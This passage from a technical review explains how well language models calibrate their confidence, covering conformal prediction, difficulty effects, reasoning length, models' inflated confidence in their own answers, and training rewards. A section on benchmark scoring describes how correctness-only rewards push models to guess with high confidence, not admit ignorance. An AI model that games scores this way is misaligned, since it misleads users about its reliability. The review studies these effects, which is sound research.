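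A range can miss the true value because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. *CausalDS* (2026) tested twelve models on estimating causal effects from data. Of the 95 per cent ranges that missed, 72 per cent were well centred but too narrow. On US health statistics, Hobor and colleagues found that the models' estimates were consistently biased, with a median of 18 per cent when the true median was 40 per cent. Widening either kind of range can make it cover the true value, but a range in the wrong place needs more widening.

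Purpose-built models can be better calibrated than language models, though still not perfectly. A model in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Refractory Alloy Design* (2026) predicted six properties of 59 test alloys. Its 90 per cent ranges contained 78 to 90 per cent of the true values, depending on the property.

### Correcting ranges with conformal prediction

An engineer who has enough questions with known answers can use conformal prediction to correct ranges that are too narrow. This method guarantees a chosen average coverage regardless of the model's original ranges, provided that the new questions resemble the known ones. The following example uses invented alloy strengths to show how the version in FermiEval works.

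1. The engineer asks the model for 90 per cent ranges for 19 alloys whose strengths are already known.
2. For each alloy, the engineer measures how far the true strength lies outside the range:

$$s_i = \max\{L_i-y_i,\; y_i-U_i\}.$$

The result is negative if the range contains the true strength. Suppose 11 ranges contain the true strength, and the other eight miss it by 3, 8, 12, 20, 26, 31, 45 and 70 MPa.

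3. The engineer sorts the $n$ results from smallest to largest and takes number $k$, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up. Here $k = 0.9\times20 = 18$, and the 18th result is 45 MPa.
4. The engineer extends every new range by 45 MPa at each end. A range of 400 to 440 MPa becomes 355 to 485 MPa.

The guarantee follows from ranking the results. If the new alloy is like the 19 known ones, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions in the sorted list. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance (18 in 20) of being among the 18 smallest, and whenever it is, the extended range contains the true strength.

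In FermiEval, this correction brought coverage close to the requested level for all the models. At the 99 per cent level, it also reduced the average Winkler score by 59 per cent, from about 293 to 119. Epstein and colleagues don't report how wide the corrected ranges were. A score of 119 could come from ranges about 100 powers of ten wide, which would contain the right answer but be too wide to be useful.

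#### Quantities on different scales

A fixed extension of 45 MPa works for alloys of similar strength, but not for a list that mixes strengths with melting points. Hobor and colleagues instead divided each error by the width of the model's range, found the factor $\hat{q}$ that covered enough of the known answers, and set the new range to

$$\hat{y} \pm \hat{q}\,(U-L),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's best estimate. This brought coverage close to 95 per cent in most cases. The factor was typically between 2 and 5, which they describe as making the ranges 2 to 5 times wider. By their formula, however, the range extends by $\hat{q}$ old widths on each side, so it becomes 4 to 10 times as wide. With a factor of 3, a range of 95 to 105 around an estimate of 100 becomes 70 to 130.

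#### How many known answers are enough

Higher levels of confidence need more known answers, because $k$ can't be larger than $n$. A 90 per cent range needs at least 9 known answers, a 95 per cent range 19, and a 99 per cent range 99. With fewer, the only range that keeps the guarantee is infinitely wide. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, but that is too few for the 95 per cent ranges they used, because $k$ would be 16 when $n$ is 15.

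An engineer who meets these minimums can still get coverage above or below the target, because the guarantee is an average over all the sets of known alloys that the engineer might have drawn. With 19 alloys and a target of 90 per cent, the coverage of later ranges typically varies by 6 or 7 percentage points from one set to another. With 99, it varies by about 3.

### Where the guarantee fails in engineering

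*PRecover 1.0* (2026) notes that conformal prediction's guarantee holds only on average and requires the known and new cases to be exchangeable. This means that shuffling the cases would not change their statistics, so the new cases cannot differ systematically from the known ones.

As with confidence in single answers, a good average can hide a poor result for one kind of question. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), the standard method was applied to questions about inventions and landmarks together, and it met the target over the whole set but not within each group. An engineer who works with both metals and plastics should therefore correct the ranges for each separately, which takes more questions with known answers.

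New materials often differ from known ones. *Prediction of lattice thermal conductivity of half-Heusler compounds by machine learning* (2026) used a related method, which lacks the formal guarantee, to predict how well a family of crystals conducts heat. Compounds with similar chemistry, or measurements from the same laboratory, can share errors, so the researchers based each compound's range only on errors from other chemical groups. The 90 per cent ranges contained 36 of 39 measured values, but they were wide. A prediction of 10 units, for example, had a range of about 3.5 to 28.5. The researchers describe this as a weak test because all the ranges came from nearly the same 39 compounds. The test could not cover chemical groups with one measured member or none, where an engineer looking for a new material would most need the prediction.

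The known alloy strengths that an engineer uses to calculate the correction probably come from handbooks and papers, which may have been in the model's training data. If so, the model's errors on those alloys will be smaller than its errors on an unpublished one, and the correction will be too small. Recent measurements that the model cannot have seen make a safer test set. The engineer also has to repeat the test when the model changes.

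Choosing the best candidate also breaks the assumption. Suppose an engineer asks for the strengths of 200 alloys and picks the one with the highest estimate. Alloys whose strength is overestimated are more likely to be picked, so the true strength of the chosen alloy is more likely than usual to fall below its range. The 90 per cent coverage applies to the 200 alloys as a group and may not hold for the one the engineer chose.

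### Confidence in predicted material properties

In *Scale-Dependent Input Representation and Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Materials Property Prediction*, Ozawa, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) tried to estimate confidence in a predicted number from its token probabilities. They used two small open Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the formation energy and bandgap of crystals. Formation energy is the energy change per atom when a crystal forms from its elements, and the bandgap largely determines whether a material conducts electricity.

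Their measure of confidence is the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities:

$$\text{mean NLL} = -\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{t\in J}\ln p_t.$$

The set $J$ contains only the tokens for the part of the number up to the decimal point, including any minus sign. A lower mean NLL means higher confidence. For example, a mean NLL of 0.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.82.

Before training on materials data, the models' predictions were very poor, and their mean negative log-likelihood (NLL) had no clear relation to their errors. Given only a chemical formula, the larger model predicted formation energies that were off by an average of 34 electronvolts per atom. Training on about 125,000 crystals cut the average error to 0.16, and predictions with lower mean NLL then tended to have smaller errors. Keeping only the more confident predictions reduced the average error for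 both model sizes and all five ways of describing the crystals.

Including the digits after the decimal point made the confidence measure worse. The predictions with the highest confidence then had larger errors than those with slightly lower confidence. Ozawa and colleagues point out that the model has many possible tokens to choose from for these digits, so the probabilities of the chosen tokens can be low even when the prediction is good.

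With the decimals left out, the model's confidence for a given crystal is the same whether it goes on to write −3.1 or −3.9, because it produces the part before the decimal point first. Confidence can be too low when the value is close to a whole number. If the true energy is −2.99, the model may split its probability between −2 and −3 and report low confidence in a prediction that is almost exactly right.

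The study is also exploratory. The researchers varied the confidence threshold on the same crystals they used to measure the errors, and they say that anyone using the method should choose the threshold on separate data. Mean NLL can rank predictions, but it doesn't give a range. To get a range, an engineer could apply conformal prediction to the errors on crystals with known properties.

For these two properties, a specialised model is still a better choice. On formation energy, a neural network designed for crystals had an average error of 0.042 electronvolts per atom, about a third of the larger Llama model's best result of 0.124. It also took about a minute to process roughly 10,000 crystals, while the language models took 2 to 16 hours.

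## When models are most overconfident

Overconfidence varied widely between tests in different technical fields, sometimes even for the same model. Much of the variation comes from question difficulty. The length of the model's reasoning and how someone asks for its confidence also matter.

### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. They preregistered the study, publishing their planned analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and got 79 per cent of the questions right. They were most overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on the easiest ones. The table gives results for three of the models on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and reading questions from a college admission test.

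| Model | Logic: accuracy | Logic: confidence | Reading: accuracy | Reading: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 99% | 83% |
| o3 | 97% | 82% | 98% | 76% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the puzzles than on the reading questions, although it got most of the puzzles wrong. The same puzzles were easy for o3, a reasoning model, which was underconfident on them. A question's difficulty therefore depends on the model, and an engineer can't judge it just by how hard the question would be for a person.

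This pattern appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. Suppose a model's confidence $c$ depends on its accuracy $a$ for each kind of question as follows:

$$c = 0.50 + 0.4a.$$

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 88% | −7 points |
| Medium | 75% | 80% | +5 points |
| Hard | 35% | 64% | +29 points |

The model lowers its confidence on harder questions, but by only 4 points for every 10 points of accuracy it loses. It is underconfident where its accuracy is above 83 per cent and overconfident below that. How overconfident it is overall therefore depends on the mix of questions. With equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, it is overconfident by 9 points. With four easy questions for every hard one and no medium ones, its average confidence almost equals its accuracy, although it is no better at judging its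 answers.

### LifeEval

Question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies only the difficulty. It gives the model an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

US government life tables give the true chance that a guess $k$ is within $r$ years:

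$$p(k,r)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i.$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest possible value of $p(k,r)$ for any guess. If the best possible guess has a 20 per cent chance of being close enough, the difficulty is 0.8. Difficulty doesn't depend on how people or models perform.

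The models adjusted their confidence too little for the margin of error allowed, so they were overconfident when it was narrow and underconfident when it was wide. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34.2 per cent, but the true chance of success was 9.6 per cent. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5 per cent and the true chance was 92.0 per cent. Poor guesses don't explain the mismatch, because the best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time on average, and most of the models came within 4 points of that.

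An engineer who asks a model to predict a foundation's settlement sets a similar margin. If the same pattern holds there, the model is most likely to be overconfident when the engineer asks for a prediction correct to the millimetre.

The models differed greatly in how far they adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the question. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty. For a model that guesses well, this slope is about 1 if its confidence never changes and 0 if its confidence falls in step with its true chance of being right. The slope averaged 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1.

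The life tables are public, so some reasoning models may have had an unfair advantage. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to use specific figures from the tables in about 71 per cent of their replies. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did, and its slope was still only 0.18, so memorised tables can't explain the whole difference.

### Hard questions that look answerable

Models are sometimes underconfident on the hardest questions. ConfidenceBench includes unanswerable questions, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On these, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that models tended to state 25 per cent confidence, the chance of guessing right, but were right more often than that. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on these questions, though it was severely overconfident when asked for the exact word at a given place in a well-known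 book.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, similarly found that they could identify the very hardest tasks, but that their difficulty ratings for the rest barely matched how often they succeeded. Adding a misleading detail to a task did the most damage when the model had rated it as easy.

The greatest risk may therefore come from questions that look routine but are not. A model can easily recognise that it doesn't know the soil strength at an unnamed site, but it may not notice that the switchboard question leaves out a detail about the layout, because the question looks like a simple request for a number.

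### Better models are not always better calibrated

If overconfidence rises as accuracy falls, weaker models should tend to be more overconfident. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, report an extreme case, though the result is probably unreliable. Kimi K2, an open model, stated 95.7 per cent confidence on average but got 23.3 per cent of answers right. On one set of four-option questions, it scored 6.6 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the scoring or the answer format.

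The confidence figures also contain an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores reportedly had a mean of 99.5 and a standard deviation of 16.1, but on a scale from 0 to 100, scores with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 7. The claim that weaker models are more overconfident depends mainly on the doubtful Kimi K2 result, because among the other three models, the most accurate was not the least overconfident.

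ConfidenceBench gives better evidence on how accuracy and calibration are related. Of its 15 models, ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate. The two models' Brier scores barely support this ranking, because they are tied when rounded and the unrounded difference is smaller than the variation between runs, but Claude also had the lower ECE.

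In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both right about 69 per cent of the time, but Gemini's ECE was 0.198 and Claude's was 0.096. An engineer choosing a model therefore can't assume that the one with the higher accuracy score also gives more reliable confidence. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5 per cent right and had an ECE of 0.053, lower than any model's.

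### Longer reasoning

The findings of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how longer reasoning affects a model's confidence. Mei, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, conclude that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort generally improves calibration.

Mei and colleagues varied how much two models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoned on five public question sets. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 per cent and expected calibration error fell by 5.5 per cent. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, more reasoning raised accuracy only slightly and made calibration worse.

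The paper's warning about overconfidence comes mostly from the questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Because every answer is wrong, the expected calibration error (ECE) on these questions equals the model's average confidence. From the lowest level of reasoning to the highest, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. The models therefore became more confident with more reasoning, even though their answers were still wrong.

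ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 200 private questions, which models could not have seen in training. Although they tested 15 models, only GPT-5 ran at different levels of effort. The table adds the Brier score that the model would have had if it had always stated its average accuracy.

| GPT-5 reasoning effort | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if confidence always equalled average accuracy | ECE |
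|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
| Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.076 |

GPT-5's Brier score improved from low to standard reasoning effort but not from standard to high. Its ECE hardly changed, varying less between effort levels than between runs. More reasoning probably helped the model mainly to separate right answers from wrong ones, which also improves the Brier score.

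The two findings can both be true, because one concerns persistent errors and the other concerns all answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and its confidence averages 90 per cent in its right answers and 80 per cent in its wrong ones. Its overall confidence is then 86 per cent, which is 26 points above its accuracy. With more reasoning it gets 75 right, and its confidence rises to 95 per cent in right answers and 87 per cent in wrong ones. Its overall confidence is now 93 per cent, only 18 points above its accuracy, but an engineer would find the remaining errors more convincing.

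#### When reasoning helps

The difference between GPQA and SimpleQA suggests that reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer, and less when it lacks a fact it needs. Mei and colleagues describe a model that was asked when one artist commissioned a work from another. It inferred 1961 from rough biographical dates and stated 75 per cent confidence, but the correct answer was 1969. More reasoning can produce more arguments for a date without supplying the missing fact. An engineer could get the same kind of answer by asking when a standard introduced a particular clause.

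Newer models don't fit this explanation perfectly. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before they solved a problem and again after they wrote out a solution. This comparison differs from varying the amount of reasoning, but it shows whether working through a problem makes confidence more accurate.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
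|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

On mathematics, Claude's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its right answers until it had solved the problems. On logic puzzles, its confidence became less accurate after solving, even though a model can work these out too. Perhaps a complete solution looked convincing even when it contained a mistake. On trivia questions, answering first made almost no difference to either model's expected calibration error (ECE).

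Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that a model commits to an answer early and then produces reasoning that supports it. Their evidence is weak because they tested the small model Llama-3.1-8B on only 47 trick questions, and their figures conflict. They report an ECE as low as 0.015, but ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, which they say was more than 0.25 at every level of reasoning.

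For tasks with several correct solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence. Models that reasoned briefly stayed highly confident even as they missed more of the solutions, while those that reasoned at length lowered their confidence as the tasks got harder. Listing every way a pump could fail is an engineering task of this kind.

#### The source of the confidence

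Reasoning can also make one source of confidence better calibrated and another worse. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text. Reasoning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in most cases, and one model's ECE on mathematical problems with pictures rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement across samples in all 16 comparisons. Token probability was usually better calibrated than agreement without reasoning, but agreement was usually better with it. An engineer who turns on reasoning to interpret a drawing therefore shouldn't keep using a threshold set for token probabilities without reasoning.

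In their test of numerical ranges, Hobor and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than the amount of reasoning, which had a significant effect in only four of nine reasoning models, and not always in the same direction.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Models also tend to be more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) measured this effect. Chat software marks each part of a conversation as coming from the user or the model. The researchers showed a model the same question and answer, changed only whether the answer was marked as the model's or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right.

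They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, repeating the test for all four options of each question. They measured confidence in three ways:

| How the model gave its confidence | Average increase when the answer appeared as its own |
|---|---|
| Probability of the token for "true" | 16 points |
| A percentage | 18 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers | 27 points |

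The effect varied widely. When the models stated a percentage, it was less than 2 points for the largest Llama model and 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model. GPT-5.2's confidence also rose, by 8 to 22 points depending on the method. Models often agree too readily with their users, which would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

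The models' confidence was also inconsistent across options. Since only one option can be right, a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100 per cent. Depending on the method, the average total was 198 to 315 per cent when the answers were presented as the model's own, and 135 to 243 per cent when they were presented as the user's.

#### Presenting the answer as the user's

As a remedy, the paper tests putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking for confidence. An engineer can do this by starting a new conversation and pasting in the question and the answer. This requires no training or special access. On MMLU, ECE was 0.10 to 0.26 lower on average when the answer was presented this way.

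The MMLU test probably exaggerates the benefit. Because the researchers asked about all four options, three quarters of the answers were wrong, so almost any reduction in confidence would have improved calibration. Suppose a model chooses its own answers, is right 80 per cent of the time, and states 85 per cent confidence. Lowering its confidence by 18 points would turn 5 points of overconfidence into 13 points of underconfidence.

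The remedy also worked when the questions had no listed options, which is closer to how engineers use models. It lowered ECE for stated percentages by an average of 0.08 on school mathematics problems and by 0.15 on an open-ended version of MMLU. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the new scores would help an engineer choose which answers to check.

#### Asking the model to find flaws

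Mei and colleagues tried another remedy, having the model review its earlier reasoning in a second session, much like the repeated reviews in the telecommunications study. A neutral request for a review made average calibration slightly worse. Asking the model to identify flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

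In one example, the models had to predict the products of two chemical reactions, and both o3-mini and Claude chose wrong answers. o3-mini's stated confidence was 95 per cent at first and after a neutral review, but fell to 75 when it was asked to find flaws. Claude described its mistaken reasoning as chemically sound, and its confidence rose from 90 per cent to 95 after every kind of review. Engineers should test a review prompt on questions with known answers, using the model they plan to use, because a prompt that reduces overconfidence in one model can increase it in another.

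#### The effect of instruction tuning

Some of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared their six models before and after this training, using the token probabilities of all four options. On average, the training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but ECE by 13.1 points. Using the chat format added another 2.7 points. Most engineers use only the trained version, so they can't avoid this effect by changing the prompt.

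### Knowledge of its own ability, or of what looks hard

A model could be less confident on a question because it lacks the knowledge to answer it, or just because the question looks hard. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate these two causes. They asked 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say only yes or no to whether they could answer questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They then checked whether the models could answer them.

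If a model's confidence reflects its abilities, it should predict where the model will do better than other models. On questions where one model rates itself able to answer and another rates itself unable, the first should be right more often. Moran and Whiting measured this with a correlation that is 0 if differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance. On general knowledge, the average over all pairs of models was only 0.037. When they compared only models with similar overall accuracy, even this small relationship disappeared.

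This result would occur if the models judged difficulty in the same way. Suppose two models give each question the same difficulty rating from 1 to 10. One answers yes to every question rated 7 or lower, and the other only to those rated 4 or lower. They disagree on questions rated 5 to 7, and the first model is always the more confident one. That difference shows only that the first model answers yes more readily, not that it is more likely to be right about those questions.

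The models' shared sense of difficulty partly matched their performance, but mainly on questions that nearly all of them got right or nearly all got wrong. On general-knowledge questions, the correlation between perceived and actual difficulty was 0.59, but it fell to 0.23 for questions on which the models disagreed.

Other models' confidence could even be a better guide to whether a model is right than its own confidence. Moran and Whiting asked one or two models from each subject about the same questions 20 times and compared the results with the average judgement of all the models. The average better predicted whether the model would be right in six of seven cases, and did about equally well in the other. For Llama 3.1-70B on scientific programming, AUROC was 0.59 for its own judgements and 0.66 for the average.

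#### Solving the problem first

In mathematics, an apparent exception, differences in confidence predicted differences in performance even between models of similar accuracy, but mainly when the researchers compared a reasoning model with one that did not reason. Many reasoning models had solved the problem while deciding whether they could, so their confidence came from an attempt at the answer.

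This matters less to an engineer than to someone studying self-knowledge, because a model's confidence after attempting a question is still useful. It also fits Kale's results on mathematics. A model's prediction that it can do a calculation is weaker evidence than its confidence after it has tried.

Moran and Whiting measured discrimination, not calibration, and a yes-or-no answer can hide small differences that a percentage would show. They also asked whether the model could succeed, not whether a finished answer was right. The result therefore doesn't show that stated confidence in a finished answer is useless.

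When two models disagree, an engineer has reason to be cautious about choosing the more confident one. If one gives a pipe diameter with 95 per cent confidence and the other gives a different diameter with 80 per cent, the first may simply state higher confidence on every question. Before choosing between them, the engineer needs to know how often each model has been right at those confidence levels on similar questions.

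## Training a model to report its confidence, and whether it works in a new field

Changing the prompt can reduce overconfidence without changing the model. Developers can also train a model on questions with known answers so that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Whether this would help an engineer depends on what the model learns and whether that carries over to subjects the training left out.

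### Why predicting text can calibrate a model

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Training reduces its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains how reducing this loss can calibrate a model, even though nobody asks it for its confidence.

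Suppose that on a large group of questions a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.70, but that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. The part of the average loss that depends on the favourite answer's probability $p$ is

$$L(p) = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p).$$

If a model assigns probability $p = 0.70$ to answers that are correct 60% of the time, its average log loss is 0.696. The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when $p = 0.60$. The model could therefore reduce its loss by lowering its probability on all these questions, without learning anything new about them. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that training finds such easy improvements, and support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

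An answer can be worded in many ways, so the theory groups wordings by meaning. To make "3.5 feet" less likely in all its forms, a model has to start adjusting its probabilities at the first token, which it can do only if it can already predict which answer it will give and how likely that answer is. The theory predicts good calibration for base models, which have had only the first stage of training, when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect good calibration after other kinds of training, or when a model reasons before answering.

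Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They measured confidence by how often a model's answers agreed across 50 runs of each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Small models were less accurate, but their answers also varied more, so their measured confidence was lower too.

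Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that calibration depends on the type of training. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers, both trained with the same loss, were better calibrated than a version further trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics. Base models that reasoned through school problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the runs. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

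The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on common misconceptions, where much of the text gives the wrong answer. The outdated engineering standards discussed earlier could cause the same problem.

### Rewards for guessing

Later training often uses reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward also does nothing to lower the model's confidence in wrong answers.

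*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the reward can also make a model's answers more uniform. Suppose one answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right and another has 40 per cent. A model that gives them in those proportions earns an average of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. A model that always gives the first earns 0.60, so training favours it. All its runs then agree, although the answer still has only a 60 per cent chance of being right.

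Measurements support this reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correctness alone. The model's accuracy improved, but its calibration error on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362. That competition has only 30 problems, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that benchmarks create a similar incentive. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

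Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 four-option questions. One declines to answer the remaining 30 and scores 70. The other guesses on them and scores about 77, but gives about 23 wrong answers. A developer who wants to top the rankings has a reason to prefer the model that guesses, though an engineer may well prefer the one that declines.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ in their instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, its expected score is

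$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when $q$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer costs nine points. (The paper gives a penalty of two points for a threshold of 75 per cent, but the formula gives three.)

The argument, which Kalai and colleagues also published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explains why a model would guess instead of declining to answer. It doesn't fully explain why the model would also state high confidence in its guess. A model that guessed and honestly stated 30 per cent confidence would get the same marks on these tests, so the tests give developers no reason to make the stated confidence accurate.

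### Rewarding an honest number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a reward for an accurate confidence. Their method works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a question and gives an answer.
2. It then writes an analysis of how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1.
3. Software compares the answer with the known one and sets $y$ to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
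4. The model receives the reward

$$R = y-(p-y)^2.$$

5. Training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats with new questions.

The first term of the reward is for a correct answer, and the second subtracts the Brier penalty for the confidence stated in that answer. At 0.9 confidence, a correct answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 0.5 confidence, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25.

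Suppose the answer has a chance $q$ of being right. As shown earlier, the expected Brier penalty is then $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. The expected value of the first term is $q$, so the expected reward is

$$E[R] = q-(p-q)^2-q(1-q) = q^2-(p-q)^2.$$

The average reward is highest when $p = q$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The average reward is then $q^2$, so the model also does better by choosing the answer more likely to be right. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 40 per cent chance earns 0.16.

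Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Adding the first term to the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, doesn't fix this problem. An answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right, reported at 50 per cent confidence, would score $0.5+\ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$ on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence.

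Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack evidence. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
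|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The base model's stated confidence was poorly calibrated, so the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in agreement across samples doesn't extend to the confidence a base model states. After training for correctness alone, ECE equalled the error rate on HotpotQA and the other datasets, and AUROC was 0.50, so the model must have stated close to 100 per cent confidence for almost every answer.

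The new reward largely solved the problem on HotpotQA, though accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On the other datasets, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as on HotpotQA (AUROC was almost the same), but it matched accuracy much less closely (ECE was seven times as high). Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error in new domains often remains high.

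The reward accounted for more of the improvement than the written analysis. Asking the model trained for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving out the analysis raised the ECE of the model trained with the new reward from 0.03 to 0.09.

A related method trains the agreement among a model's sampled answers instead of the confidence it states. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that this method cut average ECE over four question sets by up to 57 per cent compared with the untrained model.

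### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what such training teaches a model. They trained ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, each to predict its accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. They defined accuracy as the probability that the original model gave to the right option without any reasoning. A small component made the prediction by reading the model's internal activations. The trained model could no longer answer questions, so anyone using the method would have to run a second copy for the answers.

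The questions came from MMLU-Pro, medical exams and simple arithmetic. For each source, the models were trained on some topics and tested on others. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on the held-out topics.

That looks like a clear success, but a model's accuracy on a question usually goes together with how consistently it answers. Yax and colleagues therefore measured consistency separately, as

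$$\text{consistency} = 1+\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_j\ln \pi_j,$$

where $K$ is the number of options and $\pi_j$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. The formula takes no account of which option is right.

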